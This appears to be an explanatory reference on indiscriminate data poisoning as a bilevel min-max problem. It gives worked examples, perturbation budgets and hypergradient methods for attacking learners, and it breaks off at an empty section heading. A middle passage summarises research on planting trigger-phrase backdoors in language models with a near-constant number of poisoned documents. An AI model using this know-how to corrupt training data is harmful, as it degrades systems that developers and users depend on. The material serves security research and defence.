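# Data Poisoning as a Min-Max Problem: Perturbing Training Data to Raise Test Loss When the Learner Is a Black Box

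## Background: training, test loss and attacks on training data

Data poisoning is the alteration or addition of training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Machine-learning models learn from examples, which developers often collect from sources they do not control, such as web pages, product reviews and messages that users report as spam. Anyone who can write to such a source has some influence over the model. In an *indiscriminate* attack, the attacker controls a small part of the training set and wants the trained model to perform as badly as possible on ordinary new data.

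Researchers usually treat data poisoning as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the most harmful change they could make to the training data. This is difficult because the attacker can change only the data. Somebody else then trains the model on it, and the harm appears only afterwards.

### How training works

A training set is a collection of samples. Each sample has a list of numbers, called its *features*, and in supervised learning also a *label*, which is the right answer. In a spam filter, the features might count how often certain words occur, and the label might be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The model is a formula that predicts a label from the features. Its adjustable numbers are called *parameters*, written $\theta$, and training means finding values of $\theta$ that make the predictions fit the labels.

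Logistic regression is one of the simplest models of this kind. It is also the model that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, chose as the victim of their black-box poisoning attack, so it serves as the running example. It multiplies each feature by its own parameter, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z^{\top}\theta}}$$

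Here $z$ is the list of features and $p$ is the model's probability that the label $t$ equals 1. If $p$ is above one half, the model predicts 1, and otherwise 0. The *loss* measures how badly a prediction fits the true label. For logistic regression the loss on one sample is

$$\ell(\theta; z, t) = -\big[\,t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

For each sample, only one of the two terms contributes to the loss. When the label is 1, the loss is $-\log p$, which is close to zero if $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

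For example, a training set might contain three samples with a single feature each, two with $z=1$ and label 1, and one with $z=-1$ and label 0. If training starts from $\theta=0$, every probability is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.693. *Gradient descent* reduces the loss by computing the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moving the parameters a small step downhill. For logistic regression, the gradient is the average of $(p-t)z$ over the samples, which is $-0.5$ here. A step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.5 and lowers the average loss to 0.474. Training repeats such steps until the loss stops falling.

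In this example it never would stop. All three samples lie on the correct side, so a larger $\theta$ always makes the model more confident and the loss smaller, and the best $\theta$ is infinite. The standard remedy is *regularisation*, an extra term that makes large parameters costly. With it, the quantity that the learner minimises over $n$ samples is

$$g(0,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; z_i, t_i) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

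where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters. The first slot of $g$ holds the attacker's perturbation, $\delta$, so the zero in it stands for data that nobody has touched. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the three-sample model settles at $\theta\approx4.67$ and gives each sample's correct label a probability of about 0.99.

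### Training loss, validation loss and test loss

Nobody trains a spam filter in order to sort mail that people have already sorted. What matters is the loss on new data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the *test loss* as the expected loss on a sample drawn from the true distribution, that is, from whatever process generates the real data:

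$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,t)\sim p^*}\big[\ell(\theta; z, t)\big]$$

The distribution $p^*$ is unknown in practice, so experimenters estimate the test loss on samples they keep out of training. Liu and colleagues, for example, generated 1,000 artificial samples, trained on 70% of them and tested on the other 30%.

The *training loss* is the loss on the samples that the learner fits. It tends to be lower than the test loss because a flexible model can overfit, adapting to accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. With suitable regularisation and enough data the two losses stay close, and Steinhardt and colleagues rely on this in their analysis. If someone tampers with the training set, the losses can also differ because the tampered samples count towards the training loss but, by definition, not the test loss.

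The *validation loss* is measured on held-out samples separate from the training and test data. A learner uses it to choose settings such as $\lambda$. An attacker rarely has the victim's test data, but may be able to draw similar samples and use the loss on those to estimate the damage. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) did this with handwritten digits, using 100 training samples, 500 validation samples to guide the attack, and a test set of about 2,000 samples per digit that the attack did not use. The validation error was generally higher than the test error, which they attributed to the validation set's smaller size.

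Papers on poisoning often optimise the loss and then report the *error rate*, the share of test samples that the model gets wrong, or its complement, the accuracy. Loss and error rate are related but not interchangeable. Suppose the true label is 1. A model that gives this label a probability of 0.49 has a loss of 0.71 on that sample, and a model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.61, but both count as one error. An attacker could therefore raise the average loss considerably by making a few predictions extremely wrong, with little change in accuracy. Optimisers still use the loss because the error rate changes in jumps and has no useful slope. Biggio and colleagues plotted both quantities for every position of the attack point on artificial two-dimensional data and found that the loss approximated the error well.

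### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also leave training alone and target the finished model. In an *evasion* attack, they alter an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when a spammer rewords a message until it gets past the filter. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a poisoning attacker does not manipulate the test data.

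Suppose an evasion attacker shifts one of the three-sample model's test inputs from $z=1$ to $z=-0.5$. The probability of label 1 falls from 0.99 to 0.09, and the prediction flips. But $\theta$ is still 4.67, so the model classifies all other inputs as well as before.

A poisoning attacker changes the training set instead, moving the feature of one label-1 sample from 1 to $-3$ and leaving its label as it was. At $\theta=4.67$ this sample would now have a loss of about 14, so training has to change $\theta$ to reduce it. The learner retrains and gets $\theta\approx-0.19$. Because the sign of $\theta$ has changed, every prediction on untouched data changes too. An ordinary input at $z=1$ now has a probability of 0.45 and gets the label 0, and an input at $z=-1$ gets the label 1. If new data look like the original three samples, the test loss rises from 0.009 to 0.79 and the error rate from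 zero to 100%. The training loss, including the poisoned sample, is 0.68, so it understates the damage. One sample in three is a far larger share than a realistic attacker would control, and the predictions of a one-parameter model are unusually easy to reverse. But the mechanism is general, since the attacker changes the data, training on them changes $\theta$, and $\theta$ affects the predictions for every user.

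### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three aims of poisoning attacks.

*Indiscriminate* poisoning raises the model's error on clean test samples in general. NIST classifies it as an availability attack because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example from spam filtering. The attacker sends spam filled with words from legitimate emails. When the filter's owner trains it on these messages as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder.

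*Targeted* poisoning makes a model misclassify particular test samples. The attacker usually wants the model to work normally otherwise, so that nobody notices. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on speech recognition that aimed only to change how the system classified a particular person saying a particular digit.

In *backdoor* poisoning, the attacker adds training samples that contain a specific pattern, called a trigger, and gives them all the same chosen label. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of an image. The trained model associates the trigger with that label, so it assigns the label to any later input that contains the trigger. The attacker must therefore alter both the training data and the test input, whereas an indiscriminate attacker needs to alter only the training data.

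This reference concerns indiscriminate poisoning. That choice affects the mathematics because, of the three goals, only raising the average loss over all test data resembles the learner's own objective with the sign reversed. A targeted attacker wants one wrong answer and thousands of right ones, so its goal partly overlaps with the learner's.

Outsiders can get data into a training set in several ways. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between passive attacks, in which the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for a scraper to collect, and active attacks, in which the attacker sends samples directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that creating an account may be enough if a system trains on user data. Large language models give attackers more opportunities because developers train them in stages (pre-training, fine-tuning,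 preference alignment). Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, count each stage as a possible point of attack.

Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. Cinà and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from the users it was meant to learn from, and a group of extremists who submitted images of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search under the label "Jewish baby strollers". Both cases were crude, so they are weak evidence about how much a carefully computed perturbation could raise a model's average error, which has to be measured in experiments.

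### A short history, 2009 to 2020

Research on data poisoning predates the formulations that now dominate it. Zhao and colleagues credit Marco Barreno and co-authors with introducing the attacks. Research in the 2000s dealt mostly with spam filters and simple anomaly detectors. Four later papers show how the field progressed to the black-box min-max attack.

*A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla, 2009) treats the adversary and the learner as players in a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), the adversary perturbed the whole training set, and Liu and Chawla searched for its best move with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection. A follow-up in 2010 simplified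 the game to one in which the two players' payoffs add up to a constant, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues introduced a gradient-based attack on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as they can. They worked out how the trained solution shifts when one training point moves, and used this to move the point in a direction that raises the validation loss. In the example runs they report, adding one poisoned point to 100 clean ones raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping one label at random did. Their attacker knew both the learning algorithm and the training data, an assumption they call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case.

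In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues asked what the most damage any attack could do against a given defence was. They used the *minimax loss*, a min-max problem over the training loss whose value approximately bounds the worst possible test loss. The same calculation also produces a candidate attack, so a defender can compare the damage demonstrated with the damage the bound allows.

All of this work assumed that the attacker had a detailed view of the learner. Sijia Liu and colleagues dropped that assumption in a paper at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method for min-max problems uses only values of the loss and has a convergence guarantee. Sijia Liu is not the Liu of the 2009 paper.

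### Three steps from the attacker's aim to an algorithm

The resulting subject is easiest to follow as three successive steps:

1. The attacker's true problem is to change the training data so that the model which training then produces has the highest possible test loss. This is a *bilevel* problem, because one optimisation (the learner's) sits inside another (the attacker's).
2. The min-max simplification replaces the test loss with the training loss. Attacker and learner now push a single quantity, $g(\delta,\theta)$, in opposite directions.
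3. The gradient-free solution looks for a good $\delta$ in that simplified game by querying values of $g$, for an attacker who cannot compute its slope.

Each step makes the problem more tractable but could lose something the attacker cares about. The move to a shared loss is the main concern. Lu and colleagues warn that an objective built on training loss does not necessarily reflect the effect on test data. This is because $g$ includes the loss on the poisoned samples as well as the clean ones. An attacker can raise $g$ by making the poisoned samples impossible to fit, even if the learner ignores them and still classifies new data correctly. An algorithm may therefore do very well at step 3 but barely change the test loss.

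## What the attacker may change: which samples, how many and by how much

Every version of the poisoning problem needs a limit on how the attacker may change the training set. Without one, the problem has no useful answer, because a single poisoned point can sometimes change a naively trained model by an arbitrary amount, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out. The limits vary between papers, and some of the differences matter more than they seem to.

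### Altering existing records or adding new ones

In the black-box attack of Liu and colleagues, the attacker perturbs samples already in the training set. The attacker changes the features of $n'$ of the $n$ samples from $z_i$ to $z_i+\delta$, so the poisoned fraction is $\rho=n'/n$.

Steinhardt and colleagues instead let the attacker inject new samples but not change the clean ones. They argue that working systems constantly collect new data, such as product reviews and insurance claims, so adding a record takes no special access, while modifying a stored record would require compromising the system first. Lu and colleagues make the same argument and call injection the more realistic attack, especially when the learner gathers data from untrusted sources.

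This argument is convincing for records the learner already stores, but less so for records the attacker supplies. Someone who alters their own reviews before submitting them has perturbed data without breaking into anything, and the learner cannot distinguish this from injection.

The two rules still give different values of $\rho$ for the same number of poisoned samples. If the attacker perturbs 150 of 1,000 clean samples, 850 clean ones remain and $\rho$ is 15%. If the attacker injects 150 instead, all 1,000 remain and $\rho$ is 13% of the enlarged set. Steinhardt and Lu both state the budget relative to the clean data, so their percentages slightly overstate $\rho$. At the 3% budget they both use, the difference is about a tenth of a percentage point. Injection can never bring $\rho$ to 100%, however many samples the attacker adds.

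An injected sample has no original version, so the attacker can't be limited by how far the sample moves from one. Steinhardt and colleagues instead limit where the sample may lie. The learner trains only on points inside a *feasible set*, which for text might be all documents made up of permitted words.

### Features, labels and the choice of samples

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give a definition that covers most of these cases. Their bounded attacker picks a set $I$ of at most $n'$ samples and replaces each $(z_i,t_i)$ with $(\tilde z_i,\tilde t_i)$ such that

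$$\lVert \tilde z_i - z_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \lVert \tilde t_i - t_i\rVert_0 \le \nu, \qquad i\in I,\quad |I|\le n'$$

The first condition limits the change in every feature to $\varepsilon$. The second fixes the labels when $\nu=0$, which makes the attack *clean-label*, and lets the attacker change them when $\nu=1$. If $\varepsilon=0$ and $\nu=1$, the attacker can only flip labels. Sosnin and colleagues also define a stronger attacker who can replace up to $n'$ samples with arbitrary points from a bounded region.

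Liu and colleagues let the attacker change only features. Their logistic regression has no constant term, so a sample at $-z$ with label 1 has a loss of $\log(1+e^{z^\top\theta})$, the same as a sample at $z$ with label 0. Moving a sample from $z$ to $-z$ therefore has the same effect as flipping its label, so the features-only rule restricts the attacker only if $\varepsilon$ is too small for such moves.

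Sosnin and colleagues' definition also lets the attacker choose the samples. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the corrupted subset is fixed beforehand and the attacker chooses only $\delta$.

### One shared vector or one for each sample

Liu and colleagues add the same $\delta$ to every corrupted sample. In their main experiment, the training set has 700 samples with 100 features each, and $\rho=15\%$, so the attacker corrupts 105 samples. With a shared vector, the attacker chooses 100 numbers instead of the 10,500 that separate vectors would require, which would be hard to search for using loss values alone.

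A shared vector has the drawback of pushing all the corrupted samples the same way, whatever their labels. Suppose a training set has ten samples at $z=1$ with label 1 and ten at $z=-1$ with label 0. The attacker controls one sample from each group and may move each by up to 4. A shared $\delta=-4$ moves the label-1 sample to $-3$, where it contradicts the clean data, but also moves the label-0 sample to $-5$, where it still agrees with the clean data. With $\lambda=0.001$, the trained $\theta$ falls from 4.67 to 1.59, and the loss on clean data rises from 0.009 to 0.18.

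With separate perturbations, the attacker can move the label-0 sample to $+3$. Both corrupted samples then conflict with the clean ones, $\theta$ falls to 0.81, and the clean loss reaches 0.37, about twice as high as with a shared perturbation. Neither attack changes the predicted label of any clean sample. A shared vector would also reach 0.37 if the attacker could choose which samples to corrupt and picked two with the same label. So a shared $\delta$ limits the attacker mainly when the corrupted subset is a random mixture of labels.

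### Is a bounded change a small one?

The bound on the perturbation is

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon$$

It limits the largest change in any one feature. Papers often describe bounded perturbations as small, but whether they are depends on the data.

In the synthetic test of Liu and colleagues, each of the 100 features comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\varepsilon=2$. The true parameters are all ones, so apart from a little noise the label is 1 when the features have a positive sum. A shift of 2 is unremarkable for a single feature, since about one clean value in 22 lies more than 2 away from zero.

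However, the attacker can shift all 100 features at once. A clean sample has a length of about $\sqrt{100}=10$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A perturbation with every entry at $\pm2$ has a length of $\sqrt{100\times 4}=20$, twice that of a typical clean sample. The corrupted sample typically has a length of about 22.

The change is even larger in the direction that determines the label. The sum of a clean sample's features has a standard deviation of 10, so nearly all sums lie between $-30$ and 30. Setting every entry of $\delta$ to $-2$ shifts the sum by $-200$, or 20 standard deviations. Corrupted samples of both labels then cluster around $-200$, where there are no clean samples.

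Anyone who plotted the sums or the lengths would easily spot such samples, and a basic outlier filter would catch them. The attack still matters because some learners train on whatever they collect, but a result obtained with $\varepsilon=2$ on these data applies only to learners that do not inspect their training data.

More generally, with $d$ such features the attacker can shift the sum by $d\varepsilon$, while clean sums have a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$. The shift is therefore $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ standard deviations, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives the attacker more power as the number of features grows. Keeping the shift within one standard deviation in this example would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.1.

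For images, researchers can judge a perturbation by whether a person can see it. A common limit is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's brightness range. Synthetic features have no comparable standard, so for them $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the attack but does not imply that the change is hard to notice.

### Is a fraction the right budget?

For a fixed training set, the budget can be given as a fraction or a number of samples, since 15% of 700 is always 105. The weight of those samples in the loss depends on how the loss is averaged. In an ordinary average, they carry 15% of the weight. The formula that Liu and colleagues print for their experiment averages the poisoned and clean groups separately and adds the two averages. Each poisoned sample then counts 5.7 times as much as a clean one, and the poisoned group has half the total weight whatever $\rho$ is. If their code follows the printed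 formula, 15% understates the attacker's influence.

A larger training set is harder to poison if the attacker needs to control a fixed fraction of it, but easier if a fixed number of samples is enough, because there are more places to insert them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned samples it takes to put a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training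 text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% in experiments with a different backdoor, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

This number can't be assumed to hold for indiscriminate attacks. A document with a rare trigger conflicts with almost nothing in the clean data, because clean documents do not contain the trigger. The model can therefore learn both the backdoor and ordinary text, which is what the attacker wants. An indiscriminate attacker needs the model to get ordinary inputs wrong, and every clean sample trains the model against those errors.

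*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows this separation in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single neuron trained on two Gaussian clusters. Poisoning a small fraction $\rho$ of one cluster changes accuracy on clean inputs only by order $\rho^2$, even when the backdoor works well. The paper also shows that an attacker can poison fewer samples by using a stronger trigger. With a hundredth of the poisoned samples, a backdoor in a linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt a feature to the trigger, about three times as strong is enough.

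For damage to ordinary performance, the most direct measurements come from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing varying shares of junk, then compared each with a clean twin on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed a power law:

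$$\Delta \approx C\rho^{\,a}$$

In the simplest theory, $a$ would be 2. A small poisoned fraction $\rho$ moves the trained parameters by about $\rho s$. Clean training ends at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so only the curvature $G$ contributes and the loss rises by about $\tfrac12\rho^2 s^\top G s$. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. But for any positive $a$ and fixed $C$, the same 1,000 junk documents do less harm in a larger corpus, and if the corpus grows tenfold, the damage falls by a factor of $10^a$.

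Halder and colleagues needed larger fractions than backdoor studies use. Their junk was random bytes or French text, not samples optimised to do harm, so the law does not describe a worst case. Attacks that do optimise their samples have not scaled well either. Lu and colleagues ran two of them on handwritten digits with the injected share fixed at 3%, and both did less damage as the training set grew. This could be due to weak algorithms as much as to any real limit on such attacks. The evidence so far still favours measuring the attacker's limit as a fraction of the training set for indiscriminate attacks, though even a constant fraction may not cause constant damage as the set grows.

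### When all the data are perturbed

When $\rho=100\%$, the person altering the data is usually its owner, such as an artist who publishes pictures and does not want strangers to train models on them. The owner adds a faint perturbation to every image before release, so that a model trained on the images does badly on ordinary ones. Researchers call these perturbed images *unlearnable examples*. The objection that perturbation requires a break-in does not apply here, because the owner already controls the data. But the owner does not know what model a stranger will train, so the perturbations must work against any model, as Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) stress in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*.

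In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) give each image its own perturbation $\delta_i$, bounded by 8/255. They optimise the perturbation so that a simple linear classifier can predict the correct label from it alone and learns little from the picture. A neural network trained on these images learns this shortcut, which is absent from ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of one common network fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

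These perturbations are far less conspicuous than those in the synthetic test, yet they do more damage because the model has no clean samples to learn from. Liu, Chen and Zhang conclude that unlearnable examples cannot substantially reduce test accuracy if only part of the dataset is perturbed.

Success also means something different when only part of the data is perturbed. The usual test, which *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) follows, is to train one model on the mixture and another on the clean part alone. If the two are about equally accurate, the protection has worked, because the model gained nothing from the protected images. That is enough for an owner, but an indiscriminate attacker would only have made some data useless. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), adding perturbed images to clean ones generally raised accuracy slightly, although the paper's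 own method lowered it slightly when 10% to 30% of the data were perturbed.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a much larger effect. A model trained only on the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding the other half in perturbed form lowered accuracy to 69.68%. This is the kind of harm an indiscriminate attacker wants, but the perturbed images made up half of the training set.

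## The attacker's full problem: maximising the test loss of the trained model

With the limits on the perturbation settled, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\, g(\delta,\theta)$$

The *inner* level, on the right, is ordinary training on data perturbed by $\delta$. In the *outer* level, on the left, the attacker compares perturbations by the validation loss of the resulting models. The validation data are clean, so $\delta$ can change $L_{\text{val}}$ only by changing $\theta^*$.

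The validation loss in the outer level also has no regularisation term, because the penalty belongs to the defender's training procedure and not to the attacker's measure of success (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*).

### Standing in for the test data

Ideally, the attacker would put the test loss itself in the outer level. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) assume that the attacker can see the test set, because they want defences that hold even against such an attacker. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, by Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), the attacker instead splits the available data into two separate sets, trains a copy of the model on one set plus the poisoned samples,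 and measures the loss on the other. Moreira Costa and colleagues use the clean training samples in the outer level. This needs no extra data, but it measures the damage on samples that the model has also fitted.

Validation loss is a biased estimate of test loss, because the attacker chooses $\delta$ for its effect on the validation samples. The bias can be large. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) attacked a linear regression with 50 features, 100 training samples and 100 validation samples by changing the training labels within a small total budget. The validation error rose from 8.48 to about 17, but the error on 300 test samples reached only 13.3. When they picked the perturbation by random search, which fits the validation set less closely, the two errors were 11.3 and 10.7. The optimised attack therefore carried over to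 new data, but did less damage there than its validation error suggested.

### A leader and a follower

Lu and colleagues treat the formula as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker leads by choosing a perturbation and the learner follows by training on the result. They call the game non-zero-sum because the attacker and the learner optimise different losses. The learner need not take the attacker into account. The attacker's advantage comes from predicting the learner's response, which requires knowing, or guessing well, how the learner trains.

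The prediction is well defined only if training has a single outcome. This holds for logistic regression with $\lambda>0$, because Moreira Costa and colleagues prove that the regularised loss has exactly one minimum. When several values of $\theta$ tie, the problem needs a rule for which one the learner picks. Solla and Royset adopt the *optimistic* convention, which breaks ties in the leader's favour. Neural networks have many minima, and the one that training finds depends on the starting parameters and the order of the data. For them, $\theta^*(\delta)$ denotes the parameters that a particular training run returned.

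### A regression small enough to solve by hand

In the following example, the inputs are $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and each label equals its input. The model predicts $\theta$ times the input, and the loss is the squared error. There is no regularisation, so training on clean data gives $\theta=1$ and zero loss.

The attacker controls a fraction $\rho$ of the samples, half with input $+1$ and half with input $-1$, and shifts all their inputs by the same $\delta$. The labels stay as they were. A clean sample has a loss of $(1-\theta)^2$. The shifted samples have losses of $(1-\theta-\theta\delta)^2$ and $(1-\theta+\theta\delta)^2$, which average to $(1-\theta)^2+\delta^2\theta^2$. The poisoned training loss is therefore

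$$g(\delta,\theta)=(\theta-1)^2+\rho\,\delta^2\theta^2$$

The last term has the same form as the penalty $\lambda\theta^2$ from regularisation, with $\rho\delta^2$ in place of $\lambda$. The attack works by making the learner shrink its slope. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives

$$\theta^*(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+\rho\,\delta^2}$$

With $\rho=0.15$ and $\delta=2$, the trained slope is $\theta^*=0.625$. The poisoned training loss is 0.375, and the loss on clean data is $(1-0.625)^2=0.141$. Every clean sample has the same loss in this example, so the validation loss equals the test loss.

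The slope stays positive for every $\delta$, so the attack would cause no errors if the user cared only about the sign of the prediction.

### The hypergradient

It is more efficient to compute which way to move $\delta$ than to try many perturbations and retrain the model for each. Muñoz-González and colleagues consider such black-box search too computationally demanding.

To find this direction, the attacker needs the *hypergradient*, which accounts for how the learner's $\theta$ changes in response to $\delta$. With $\theta$ held fixed, the derivative of $L_{\text{val}}$ with respect to $\delta$ is zero, because the clean data do not contain $\delta$. Lu and colleagues point out that simple gradient descent ascent therefore gives the attacker a zero gradient, since it updates each player with the other held fixed.

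*Implicit differentiation* provides it. After training, the slope of the training loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta\, g\big(\delta,\theta^*(\delta)\big)=0$$

This holds for every $\delta$, so the left side does not change as $\delta$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\delta$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\,g+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,g=0$$

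The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}g$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters and is called the *Hessian*. Solving for the learner's response and applying the chain rule to $L_{\text{val}}$ gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\delta L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big)=-\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\,g\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,g\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

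The first factor, the mixed second derivative, measures how much a change in $\delta$ changes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that gradient change into a change in the trained parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves sharply. The last factor measures how the parameter change affects the validation loss.

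In the regression at $\delta=2$, the mixed derivative is $4\rho\delta\theta^*=0.75$, the Hessian is $2+2\rho\delta^2=3.2$, and the slope of the validation loss is $2(\theta^*-1)=-0.75$. The hypergradient is

$$-\,0.75\times\frac{1}{3.2}\times(-0.75)=0.176$$

Increasing $\delta$ from 2 to 2.1 should therefore raise the clean loss by about 0.0176. Retraining the model raises it by 0.0179. The table shows the same calculation for other shifts.

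| Shift $\delta$ | Trained $\theta^*$ | Poisoned training loss | Clean test loss | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.130 | 0.017 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.176 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.330 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.706 | 0.498 | 0.147 |

An attack then trains the model on the current poisoned data, computes the hypergradient, moves $\delta$ a small distance along it, and pulls $\delta$ back inside the allowed range if it has left. It repeats these steps until the validation loss no longer rises. In this example, the hypergradient is zero at $\delta=0$, so an attacker who started from clean data would never change $\delta$, even though $\delta=0$ is the worst choice for the attacker.

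### What the formula costs

The inverse Hessian is the hardest factor to compute. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and Muñoz-González and colleagues state that inverting it takes computation proportional to $p^3$. A logistic regression that classifies 784-pixel images into ten digits has 7,850 parameters, so its Hessian has about 62 million entries, which a laptop can store. BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, would have a Hessian with more than $10^{16}$ entries.

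Nobody needs to write out the whole matrix, however. The attacker can instead find the vector $v$ that solves

$$\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,g\big)\,v=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

The *conjugate gradient* method solves such systems step by step, using only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients, because it can be approximated from the difference between the gradient at $\theta$ and the gradient a small distance away.

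The derivation assumed that the slope of $g$ is exactly zero, so the formula is right only once the learner has finished training. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) calls this the main drawback of implicit differentiation, since the attacker has to train the model to convergence for each hypergradient. The formula also fails if the Hessian has no inverse, which is common in neural networks.

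### Ways round the cost

An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training sample moved or counted for more. It uses the curvature at the current solution, so it requires no retraining. In the regression, extrapolating from $\delta=2$ to $\delta=3$ predicts a slope of 0.391 and a clean loss of 0.371. The true values are 0.426 and 0.330, so the estimate is usable but exaggerates the damage. Extrapolating from $\delta=0$ predicts no damage at any shift.

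Koh and colleagues base one of their attacks on influence functions and reduce the work further by placing all the poisoned samples at a few distinct points. They prove that two points are enough for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. Moreira Costa and colleagues point out that the theorem allows fractional copies of a sample, so it does not directly cover an attacker who must add a fixed whole number of samples with each label.

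In another attack, Koh and colleagues first choose *decoy parameters*, which have a high test error but a low training error, and then look for poisoned samples that would make training produce those parameters. This avoids repeated training, but the choice of decoy parameters limits how effective the attack can be.

Muñoz-González and colleagues use back-gradient unrolling, which doesn't assume that training has finished. They run $T$ steps of gradient descent and differentiate through those steps, from the last to the first. Instead of storing the parameters from every step, they recover them as needed by running gradient descent in reverse. In their experiments on spam and malware, 80 to 200 steps were enough for stable gradients. On spam filtering, the attack raised the error of a logistic regression to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data.

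Unrolling too few steps makes the hypergradient too small. If we unroll the regression from $\theta=0.625$ with a step size of 0.1, one step gives a hypergradient of 0.056, about a third of the true value. Five steps give 0.150 and ten give 0.172.

In **total gradient descent ascent**, Lu and colleagues alternate between updating the learner and the attacker. The learner takes ordinary gradient steps on $g$, and the attacker follows the hypergradient formula, evaluated at the learner's current parameters instead of the fully trained ones. They use conjugate gradient to compute the inverse-Hessian term. They also train a separate network to generate the poisoned samples, so the attack produces tens of thousands at once and its running time does not grow with the attacker's budget. Earlier attacks mostly optimised one sample at a time.

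A **metagradient** is the derivative of a trained model's loss with respect to any choice made before training, computed through the whole run. If the choice is $\delta$, the metagradient is the hypergradient of that particular run. Metagradients suit neural networks because they require neither a single minimum nor an invertible Hessian. The main obstacle is memory. A common remedy is to save the parameters at a few checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, which takes more time but works even when training cannot run exactly in reverse.

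Other methods avoid the Hessian by turning the bilevel problem into a single-level one. They treat the condition that the learner has finished training as a constraint and penalise violations of it, as *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) does.

### A solver from 2026

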